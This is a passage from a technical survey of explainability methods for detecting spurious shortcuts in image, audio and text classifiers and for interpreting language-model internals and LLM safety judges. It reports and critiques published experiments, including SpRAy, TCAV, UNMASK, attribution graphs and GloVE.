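- False alarm: how closely the two models' maps match on an image with the signal. High values are bad, because the normal model's map then suggests a reliance that does not exist.

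The table shows the results for bone age. The first three methods are the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backprop is a variant of backpropagation that discards negative values during the backward pass.

| Measure | Tag, first three methods | Tag, Guided Backprop | Blur, first three methods | Blur, Guided Backprop |
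|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown signal | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The maps highlight a visible tag if the user explains an image that contains it. They hardly show the blur, for which the first measure stayed at or below 0.35 on all three tasks. The false-alarm values are moderate, so a normal model's map also tends to highlight a tag that the model ignores.

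The values for unknown signals are harder to interpret. They range from 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on Adebayo and colleagues' own scale, so the reliant model's maps did look different from the normal model's. Two normal models with different random starting weights would probably also produce somewhat different maps, and without that comparison we can't tell whether a user would have grounds for suspicion. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from these values that the maps do not reveal an unknown signal.

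They also tested TCAV, which scores how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines. When they tested for each feature directly, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only the parts of the hand that radiologists examine, the scores of models that relied on these features were statistically indistinguishable from those of normal models. Finally, they tested a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It ranks tagged training images highly when explaining a tagged X-ray, so it helps only a user who chooses a tagged X-ray to explain.

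The most direct evidence comes from a study by Adebayo and colleagues with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of the two groups that there might be spurious signals. The table shows median ratings.

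| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Reliant model, not told | Reliant model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who knew about possible signals and used TCAV rejected the reliant model. Among participants who had not been told about possible signals, SmoothGrad and TCAV did lower the median rating for the reliant model from 4 to 3, and left the normal model at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an undecided developer might well release the model.

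### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the explanations contain more information than this test suggests. They replaced the human user with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 models that rely on it and 100 that do not, each from different starting weights. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell from a single explanation which kind of model produced it. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

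The tasks were to recognise simple shapes in artificial images, and the signals were a small square in the corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole image.

| Images and signal | Integrated Gradients | Influential training images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Flat shapes, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
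| 3D objects, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3D objects, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3D objects, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

For the 3D objects, a model affected by the signal could be identified from its heat maps at least 98% of the time, even when the explained image lacked the signal and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would alert a person.

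They also criticise the similarity measures, with good reason. They constructed heat maps that were either ideal or pure noise. The noise scored 0.51 on their own test, as it should. On Adebayo and colleagues' three measures, the noise scored 0.97, 1.00 and 1.00 and the ideal maps scored 1.00, 0.99 and 0.99, so those measures barely distinguish a perfect explanation from pure noise.

However, Adebayo and colleagues ask what a person would notice, whereas Cardozo and colleagues ask whether the explanations contain any trace of the signal. The classifier Cardozo and colleagues used learned to recognise the trace from 70 models with the same signal. An auditor with one model and an unknown signal has no such examples, since collecting them would require knowing the signal. The classifier also labels a model only "reliant" or "normal" and does not identify the signal. Its success on unrelated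 images suggests that it recognises a side effect of training on contaminated data. If that side effect were similar for many signals, a classifier trained on known signals might detect unknown ones, but Cardozo and colleagues did not test this.

### Clustering many heat maps

A person who looks at heat maps one at a time can easily miss a pattern that occurs in a few per cent of them. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to find such patterns. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the body language of the people around it. A Clever Hans predictor is a model that similarly gets the right answer by relying on an irrelevant cue. Ordinary test accuracy does not expose it, because the test images usually contain the same cue.

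The input to SpRAy is a model and a set of images from one class:

1. Compute a heat map for each image. Lapuschkin and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, until the pixel scores add up to the output.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps by spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities.
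4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, which indicates well-separated groups, and show those groups to the user.

They applied it to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs. The horse images fell into four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other surroundings. In the other two, one of upright images and one of wide ones, it relied on a photographer's source tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the prediction "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

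Lapuschkin and colleagues had already found the tag by looking at individual heat maps, but SpRAy also revealed a feature they had not known about. In a neural network they had fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC photographs, it showed an unexpected group among the aeroplanes. The network accepts only square images, so the software pads the borders, and for aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue sky. The network had learned to recognise that padding, which the researchers had not noticed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

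Clustering would also work on the loan data, using each applicant's three SHAP values as the coordinates of a point. Among applicants with the same income, rural women are at least 0.28 from everyone else, while rural men are only 0.14 from urban men. Clustering would separate the rural women, although sex has the lowest aggregate SHAP value of the three features.

SpRAy can miss a signal for several reasons. It finds patterns that recur often, so a signal in only a handful of images forms no group. It compares the shrunken heat maps position by position, which is presumably why one kind of tag produced two groups. A tag whose position varied from image to image might produce none. A blur that hardly shows up in the heat maps has little effect on the clusters. SpRAy outputs only groups of similar heat maps, so a person still has to work out what the maps in each group have in common. *Software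 for dataset-wide XAI* describes packages that automate the computation, with Zennit producing the heat maps and CoRelAy the clusters.

For sound, *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) also automates the naming. Its pipeline looks for concepts that recur in explanations of which moments in a recording mattered. The tests covered five planted signals, four of which the classifiers learned as shortcuts. The pipeline clearly named three of those four and reported the other, wind, as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models without shortcuts.

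### Scores for concepts that the user defines

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which lets users ask about concepts such as "stripes" instead of pixels. The user supplies example images of the concept, sometimes as few as 30, and a set of random images. The method runs both sets through the network, records the activations in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets' activations. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept.

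For an image x of class k, let a(x) be its activations in that layer and h the network's score for class k as a function of the activations. The sensitivity to the concept is the rate at which the score changes when the activations move in the direction v:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of class-k images for which S(x) is positive. Any set of images yields a direction v, even if that direction is meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

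When Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, stripes scored high for zebras and red scored high for fire engines. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although neither network had gender as a label. Kim and colleagues describe the results on gender and race as confirming a suspicion, which is what TCAV is designed to do.

They also checked TCAV against a known answer. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed in the image, some of them wrong. They then measured each network's accuracy on images without captions to find out whether it relied on the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. When 50 people used heat maps to judge which of the two mattered more to a network, they were right only 52% of the time, and they were very confident about as often when wrong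 as when right. The participants already knew both candidates, so people can fail to confirm even a specific suspicion from heat maps.

TCAV misses every concept for which nobody collects examples, and Adebayo and colleagues' experiment suggests that an untested signal does not affect the scores of the tested ones. The TCAV score also counts only the sign of S(x), so a concept that slightly raises the model's output for 90% of images and greatly lowers it for the rest still gets 0.9. A related method, ACE, needs no collected examples because it cuts images into segments and uses groups of similar segments as concepts. Adebayo and colleagues found that its segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images they tried, and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

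### Counterfactual images

Counterfactual explanations show what would have to change in an input for the model to give a different output, whereas heat maps show which parts of the input influence the output. For photographs, a generator draws the altered image. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) illustrates this with faces that a classifier labels "not smiling". The counterfactual is true if the altered face smiles. It is false if the classifier now answers "smiling" but the mouth is unchanged, and the difference between the original and altered images then shows what the classifier relies on instead.

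Hackstein and Bender turn this into a detection procedure that requires no list of signals. It uses a classifier, an image generator and a teacher, in practice a human expert, who labels each altered image. Whenever the teacher disagrees with the classifier's new label, the procedure has detected a spurious signal. It then adds the labelled counterfactuals to the training data to correct the classifier.

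They tested it on faces and hospital tissue slides, using 1,000 counterfactuals each and a second model, trained on better data, in place of the expert. With 100 images of the rare class and 1,000 of the common one, the correction raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 77.6 to 89.6 for smiling, from 80.1 to 88.1 for recognising men and from 87.8 to 92.0 for the tissue slides. These scores measure the corrected classifier's performance, not how many spurious signals the procedure found or missed, and some of the gain may come from having more training images.

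The method can reveal only signals that the generator can draw. It can also stop after finding the easiest change. In the loan model, a high-income rural woman would be approved if she were a man or if she lived in a town, but software that returns one counterfactual may return only the change of address. The reproducibility study therefore calls for a diverse set of counterfactuals for each image, each ideally changing a single concept.

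### Proposing cues for text and testing them

For text classifiers, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate both the guessing and the checking. The input is a classifier and its training data:

1. The language model GPT-4o reads small batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A different language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code.
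2. The software runs every pattern on 5,000 training examples and keeps those that are associated with a label, both in one part of the data and in a held-out part. It selects the ten best.
3. It looks at texts that contain the cue but whose correct label contradicts it, and checks whether the classifier predicts the cue's label unusually often.
4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the cue without changing the correct label, and Qwen3-32B verifies the label. The cue counts as used if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than three percentage points and the fall is statistically significant.

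The last step is a paired test on a feature that nobody had to name. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 rewritten texts kept their correct label.

The main experiment used MNLI, a dataset in which a classifier must decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, of which 172 remained after checking and removing duplicates. Of the final ten, the BERT classifier used nine and the RoBERTa classifier used six. The table shows five of the ten. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

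| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Fall in BERT's probability, points | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | follows | 3.49 | 15.0 | both |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long | neither | 3.26 | 11.1 | both |
| The second sentence has a negation | contradicts | 2.86 | 7.9 | both |
| "there", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | contradicts | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT |
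| "always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradicts | 10.01 | 7.4 | neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. The principle is right, but this example is weak. The probability fell more than it did for the cue in the row above, and the test failed because it had only 27 different sentence pairs, which by their own calculation gave it a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size. RoBERTa is better evidence, since its probabilities barely moved for three of BERT's cues.

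Sentiment classification served as a control. Words such as "excellent" and "terrible" correlate strongly with the label, but removing them while preserving the sentiment changed BERT's probabilities by less than one percentage point on average. Of the 13 cues the test could check, it flagged none as a shortcut, which was the correct result.

On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, both classifiers used all ten selected cues. Six of the cues contained words for groups such as Muslims or Black people, and together they covered every identity that human annotators had marked except "male" and "female", six of eight in all. Another cue, for social issues such as racism and sexism, touches on gender, but the list does not show how the classifiers react to comments that mention men or women. The largest effect, 67 points for BERT, came from insults such as "idiot".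 Insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so someone still has to decide whether each cue a classifier uses is spurious.

Ravuru and Srivastava also compared ways of finding cues by using each method's cues to retrain BERT's last layer on balanced groups. Accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% with UNMASK's cues and to 68.2% with statistically tested single words. But with a different correction method, single words that had not been statistically tested did better than UNMASK's cues, at 69.3% against 66.0%.

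The MNLI cues were largely known already, which let Ravuru and Srivastava check their results. But GPT-4o's training data probably included descriptions of these shortcuts, so recovering them is weaker evidence of discovery than SpRAy's detection of the blue padding. The pipeline also discards any pattern that does not correlate with the labels, so it would miss a quirk of the model that does not come from them. It requires a pattern to occur at least five times in the 3,500 examples used for the initial search, so it would usually miss a cue found in one text in a thousand. It also cannot detect topic, style or other properties that no line of code can test.

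A search that finds nothing is therefore hard to interpret. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench2, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, without a classifier to test. They found cues in most parts of it, such as long answers losing and apologetic refusals winning. In the part on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed, and they could not tell whether that part contained no cues or only cues their patterns could not express.

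## Summaries of what happens inside language models

Researchers can attribute a language model's output to quantities inside the network as well as to the words in the input. The model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, and each number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite this list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries, called features, often stand for something a person can recognise, such as Chinese text. Nobody chose the features in advance, so researchers have to work out what each one means as well as how much it matters.

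### SHAP values for internal features

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP values identify the features that affect a model's behaviour. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, with a sparse autoencoder that has 32,768 features at layer 7. The texts were one-sentence film reviews labelled positive or negative. GPT-2 doesn't produce such labels, so they trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the features at the last token of each sentence. A linear probe was right 76% of the time, and a small neural network that received only 116 of the features was right 74% of the time. They computed SHAP values for the probes' outputs and averaged each feature's signed values over 2,000 sentences to get its global score.

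They then checked the scores against GPT-2's behavior. For each of 100 sentences, they took the 20 features with the largest local SHAP values and the 20 with the largest global scores. They switched off one feature at a time and measured how much this changed GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table shows the average rank correlation between scores and measured effects. "Importance" compares only their sizes, and "direction" takes their signs into account.

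| Probe and features compared | Importance, local | Importance, global | Direction, local | Direction, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all chosen features | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| Linear, active features only | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural network, all chosen features | 0.35 | −0.22 | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Neural network, active features only | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

Across all the chosen features, the local scores ranked importance better than the global scores in every sentence. But most features are inactive in any given sentence, and switching off an inactive feature changes nothing. Unlike a global average, local SHAP values reflect which features are active in each sentence. Among active features alone, the difference between local and global scores was not statistically significant for the linear probe, and the global scores were clearly better for the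 neural network.

The local scores were still better than the global ones at indicating direction, and Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys directional information. For the linear probe, this is largely a result of arithmetic. In any linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its difference from the mean, which here is its average activation in 100 background sentences. The test and background sentences come from the same collection, so this difference averages out to nearly zero over the test sentences, as the signed means did in the loan model. The sign of what remains depends on whether the feature happened to be more or less active than usual in the background sentences. All 100 test sentences share the same global scores, so a single unlucky background sample could explain why the correlations are negative instead of zero.

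A test on all 116 features supports this explanation. When Xie and Al-Moubayed increased each feature's activation instead of switching it off, the direction of the effect had a correlation of 0.41 with the linear probe's weights and −0.05 with the averaged SHAP values. The weights are also a global summary, so such a summary can preserve the direction of a feature's effect if it summarises the right quantity.

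Even the local scores predicted direction poorly, partly because the SHAP values explain a probe while the intervention measures GPT-2's choice of next word, and the probe and GPT-2 may use different features. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed fairly well on the neural network, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but this did not make them accurate about GPT-2.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so they knew what had changed. When they added a short clause with an emotional word, SHAP picked out the features whose activation had changed, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.79. When they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, the area was 0.52, barely better than guessing. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another reason may be that the features that responded to the word are now inactive, which leaves little for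 SHAP to attribute.

### One graph for each prompt

A ranking of features doesn't show how they work together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed attribution graphs at the AI company Anthropic to show the steps between a prompt and the model's next token:

1. Train a variant of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's multilayer perceptrons, the parts that process each token separately. Putting it in their place gives a replacement model made of readable features.
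2. Take one prompt, add a correction for the replacement model's remaining errors, and fix the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The corrected version gives exactly the original model's output on this prompt.
3. Draw an arrow from each active feature to the later features it affects. The strength of an arrow is the first feature's activation times the weight of the connection, and the arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
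4. Remove the parts that contribute little to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

For example, a model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter in the right position, and from those features to the output.

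The correction makes the graph exact for its own prompt, but the replacement model alone is much less accurate. The replacement for an 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The original model may also reach the same output by different steps than those in the graph, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features in the original. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much switching off the first changed the second.

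Each attribution graph is a local explanation, because the active features, the correction and the attention pattern all change with the prompt. The graph also doesn't explain why the model attended where it did, because the attention pattern is held fixed. When a model answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph linked the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found features that seem to mark the correct option only after further investigation.

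Researchers looking for a circuit, the part of a network that carries out a task, usually average each connection's importance over a dataset to get a more general picture. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this assumes every example involves the same computation. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, 2026) examined a task in which a model must complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to". The circuits for single prompts fell into distinct clusters, and the model identified the right name by a different mechanism in each. An average over all prompts would mix these mechanisms and might describe none of them.

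Graphs for different prompts can share features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compared graphs from 100 prompts for each of several concepts, such as toxicity. The graphs differed from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted a concept appeared in them 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) keeps one fact fixed, varies its wording over m prompts, and combines a feature's scores s₁, …, s_m with a power mean:

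((1/m) · Σ sₚ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The choice of ρ can reverse a ranking, as the choice of formula did for SHAP values. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four wordings, and another scores 4 on one wording and 0 on the other three. With ρ = ½, which favors features that recur, their combined scores are 1 and 0.25. With ρ = 2, which favors strong effects on any wording, they are 1 and 2. The method also discards features that change direction between wordings, which removes noise but also any feature whose effect really depends on the wording.

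### Connections that hold for every prompt

The transcoder's weights don't depend on the prompt, so the direct connection between two features has a fixed strength, called a virtual weight. Multiplying this weight by the first feature's activation gives that feature's direct contribution to the second on a given prompt. Virtual weights could in principle give a global explanation without averaging over prompts, but Ameisen and colleagues found most of them hard to understand.

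Interference is one reason the weights between features can mislead. Features write to and read from a shared list of numbers that is much shorter than the list of features, so nearly every pair has some connection, even if the two are never active together. A large weight may therefore be a side effect of squeezing many features into a small space. In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) suggest that interference may be the main obstacle to global analysis and explain that Anthropic designed attribution graphs largely to avoid it.

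Ameisen and colleagues reduce interference by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how active the first feature is when the second is active:

adjusted weight = V · E[a₁ · a₂] / E[a₂]

Here V is the virtual weight, a₁ and a₂ are the two activations, and E is the average over a large collection of text. If two features are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero however large V is. For a feature that promotes names of games, this removed many unrelated connections from the top of the list. But it also removes connections through which one feature always prevents another from activating, because those two are never active together. Such suppression can matter. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress features that represent being unable to answer.

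The adjusted weights describe the model only on ordinary text. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A connection between two features that never occur together in ordinary text could still affect the output if an attacker found a prompt that activates both.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic were the first to measure the harm done by a particular interference weight in a trained language model, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a model with one layer and 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. To complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model must predict what follows the token "IN", but the largest direct connection from "IN" makes "utions" more likely.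 In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so this connection can only make predictions worse, though other parts of the model normally outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues measure a connection's effectiveness by how much removing it would change the output probabilities, and its helpfulness by how much removing it would increase the prediction error. Large weights could be helpful, harmful or irrelevant, but the most effective connections were nearly all helpful, so effectiveness is a better guide to helpfulness than weight size. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the error by 0.01 nats, compared with a total error of about 3.3 nats at the end of training, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats.

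Even so, there are still far too many connections to read. In a random sample, 48% of connections had positive average helpfulness. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take 2.4% of the connections, and 99% would take 13.6%. Even the smaller share is about eight million connections for a one-layer model. They conclude that identifying interference is necessary but not sufficient for reading global circuits, and that the next step is to find better building blocks than the current features.

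### Rules for features

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) derives rules from the weights of GPT-2 Small's attention layers. A rule might be that a feature activates when "then" follows an earlier "If". An absence rule describes what prevents activation. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" might promote "English", but "Montreal" followed by "speaks" would suppress it.

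People usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, but these texts don't show what keeps it inactive. Friedman and colleagues found absence rules, which describe what keeps a feature inactive, in over a quarter of first-layer features. They report that about 100 simple rules each describe most features well, although features in later layers needed more rules and the rules fit them less closely. They tested the rules on each feature's strongest examples and on texts where it was inactive, so the tests left out weak activations.

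A May 2026 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes groups of features that have similar top examples and promote similar words, but affect the model's behaviour differently. A global explanation that merged such features under one label would hide the difference.

### Rules for language-model judges

Companies use language models as judges, for example to decide whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, describe a judge's decisions with rules in ordinary language. Their method needs no access to the judge's internal features. It first builds a local explanation of each decision:

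1. A separate language model proposes concepts that support each possible verdict.
2. LIME finds the words in the request that most influenced the judge.
3. Another language model discards concepts that these words do not support.

One judge wrongly labelled the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. According to the explanation, it did so because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry". The "despite" part helps a developer see which exception the judge should have made.

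A program called GloVE builds global rules by grouping similar concepts that support the same verdict. A language model proposes several labels for each group, and a checking program picks the label implied by the most concepts in the group. GloVE replaces those concepts with the label, keeps their links to the conflicting concepts, then repeats the process. A resulting rule might be "harmful if the request is about making weapons, despite a video game or a cooking context". Merging can create combinations that no local explanation contained. If one request concerned a knife for cooking and another a bomb in a game, the merged rule also covers a bomb for cooking.

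The checking step compares labels with concepts, not with the judge's decisions, so Gajcin and colleagues measured fidelity separately on seven datasets and two judges. They compared GloVE with GELPE, an earlier method that fits a decision tree to the words that mattered in individual decisions. The table shows fidelity as a percentage.

| Dataset | Granite Guardian, GloVE | Granite Guardian, GELPE | Llama Guard, GloVE | Llama Guard, GELPE |
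|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88 | 61 | 93 | 97 |
| BeaverTails | 71 | 71 | 73 | 73 |
| HarmBench | 98 | 34 | 97 | 99 |
| OpenAIMod | 83 | 71 | 57 | 68 |
| SafeRLHF | 84 | 56 | 70 | 61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95 | 22 | 97 | 99 |
| XSTest | 74 | 52 | 60 | 63 |

For Granite Guardian, GloVE did better than GELPE on six datasets and equally well on the seventh. For Llama Guard, it did better on only one. The rules' agreement with the judges was highest on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, but it is least informative there because these datasets consist of harmful requests. A rule that labels everything harmful would probably agree with a competent judge about as often. On XSTest, which includes many harmless requests that sound dangerous, the rules disagreed with the two judges on 26% and 40% of requests.

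Without the checking step, fidelity for Granite Guardian fell from 88% to 5% on AgentHarm and from 80% to 73% on SafeRLHF. For Llama Guard on OpenAIMod, fidelity rose from 56% to 73%, but the F1 score fell from 0.60 to 0. The unchecked rules therefore agreed with the judge on practically none of the texts it labelled harmful, and their higher fidelity came from those it labelled harmless.

Gajcin and colleagues also count it as a strength that the rules are less sensitive to rewording than the judges. When they pasted unrelated text around the OpenAIMod examples, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the rules' accuracy rose by 4. That would be good if the rules were replacing the judge, but it is a fault in an explanation, because a reader would not learn from the rules that irrelevant text can change the judge's decisions.

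Eighteen people used either GloVE's or GELPE's rules to predict a judge's verdict on ten XSTest requests. Those with GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those with GELPE's 58%, which is not a significant difference. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules.

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, look for an LLM judge's preferences without starting from a list of suspected biases. They collected 27,734 pairs of answers to the same prompt and asked GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash which answer was better. A separate model turned each answer into a list of numbers, and a sparse autoencoder learned 32 features of the difference between the two lists. A language model described each feature from five examples, and another checked the description on 100 more pairs.

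Of the 32 descriptions, 18 passed the check, compared with 4 for principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. All three judges favoured answers that stressed concrete, measurable steps over flexibility, while people leaned slightly the other way. On legal questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 was more cautious than the site's users about advice to take direct action, such as filing a lawsuit.

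These readable features predicted the judges' choices only modestly, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.61 to 0.66. Features from a network trained to predict the choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most 6 of those features' 32 descriptions passed the check. Wedgwood and colleagues therefore found some of the judges' preferences but left much of their behaviour unexplained. The features also describe the answers rather than the judge's internal workings, so an apparent preference for concrete answers might be a preference for something that tends to accompany concreteness.

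### Too many possible prompts

Each of these methods answers a different question, and the answer holds for a particular set of inputs.

| Method | Question | Inputs it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Local SHAP values of features | Which features push this probe's output up or down? | one sentence |
| Averaged SHAP values of features | Which features tend to matter to this probe? | the sampled sentences |
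| Attribution graph | Through which steps did the model reach this output? | one prompt |
| Adjusted global weights | Which features directly promote which others? | the texts used for the adjustment |
| GloVE rules | Which concepts go with this judge's verdicts? | requests like those in the datasets |
| Wedgwood and colleagues' features | How do the answers that a judge prefers differ from the others? | the collected pairs of answers |

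Researchers cannot extend the last column to all inputs by sampling them evenly, because nearly all possible inputs are gibberish. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens. Shuffling the tokens of real texts separately at each position, as one shuffles the columns of a loan table, would also produce mostly gibberish. Researchers therefore choose a collection of texts, and a "global" result is an average over that collection. If a behaviour occurs on one prompt in a million, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including an example, and a 95% chance requires about three million prompts.

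Unlike most tasks, simple arithmetic has few enough inputs to test them all. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. Most connections among the features active on these sums made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted answers ending in 5. The plots also exposed mistakes they had made when labelling features from examples in ordinary text, such as taking a "6 plus 9" feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5. A similar mistake would be much harder to find in a feature related to refusing harmful requests, because there is no complete set of prompts to plot.
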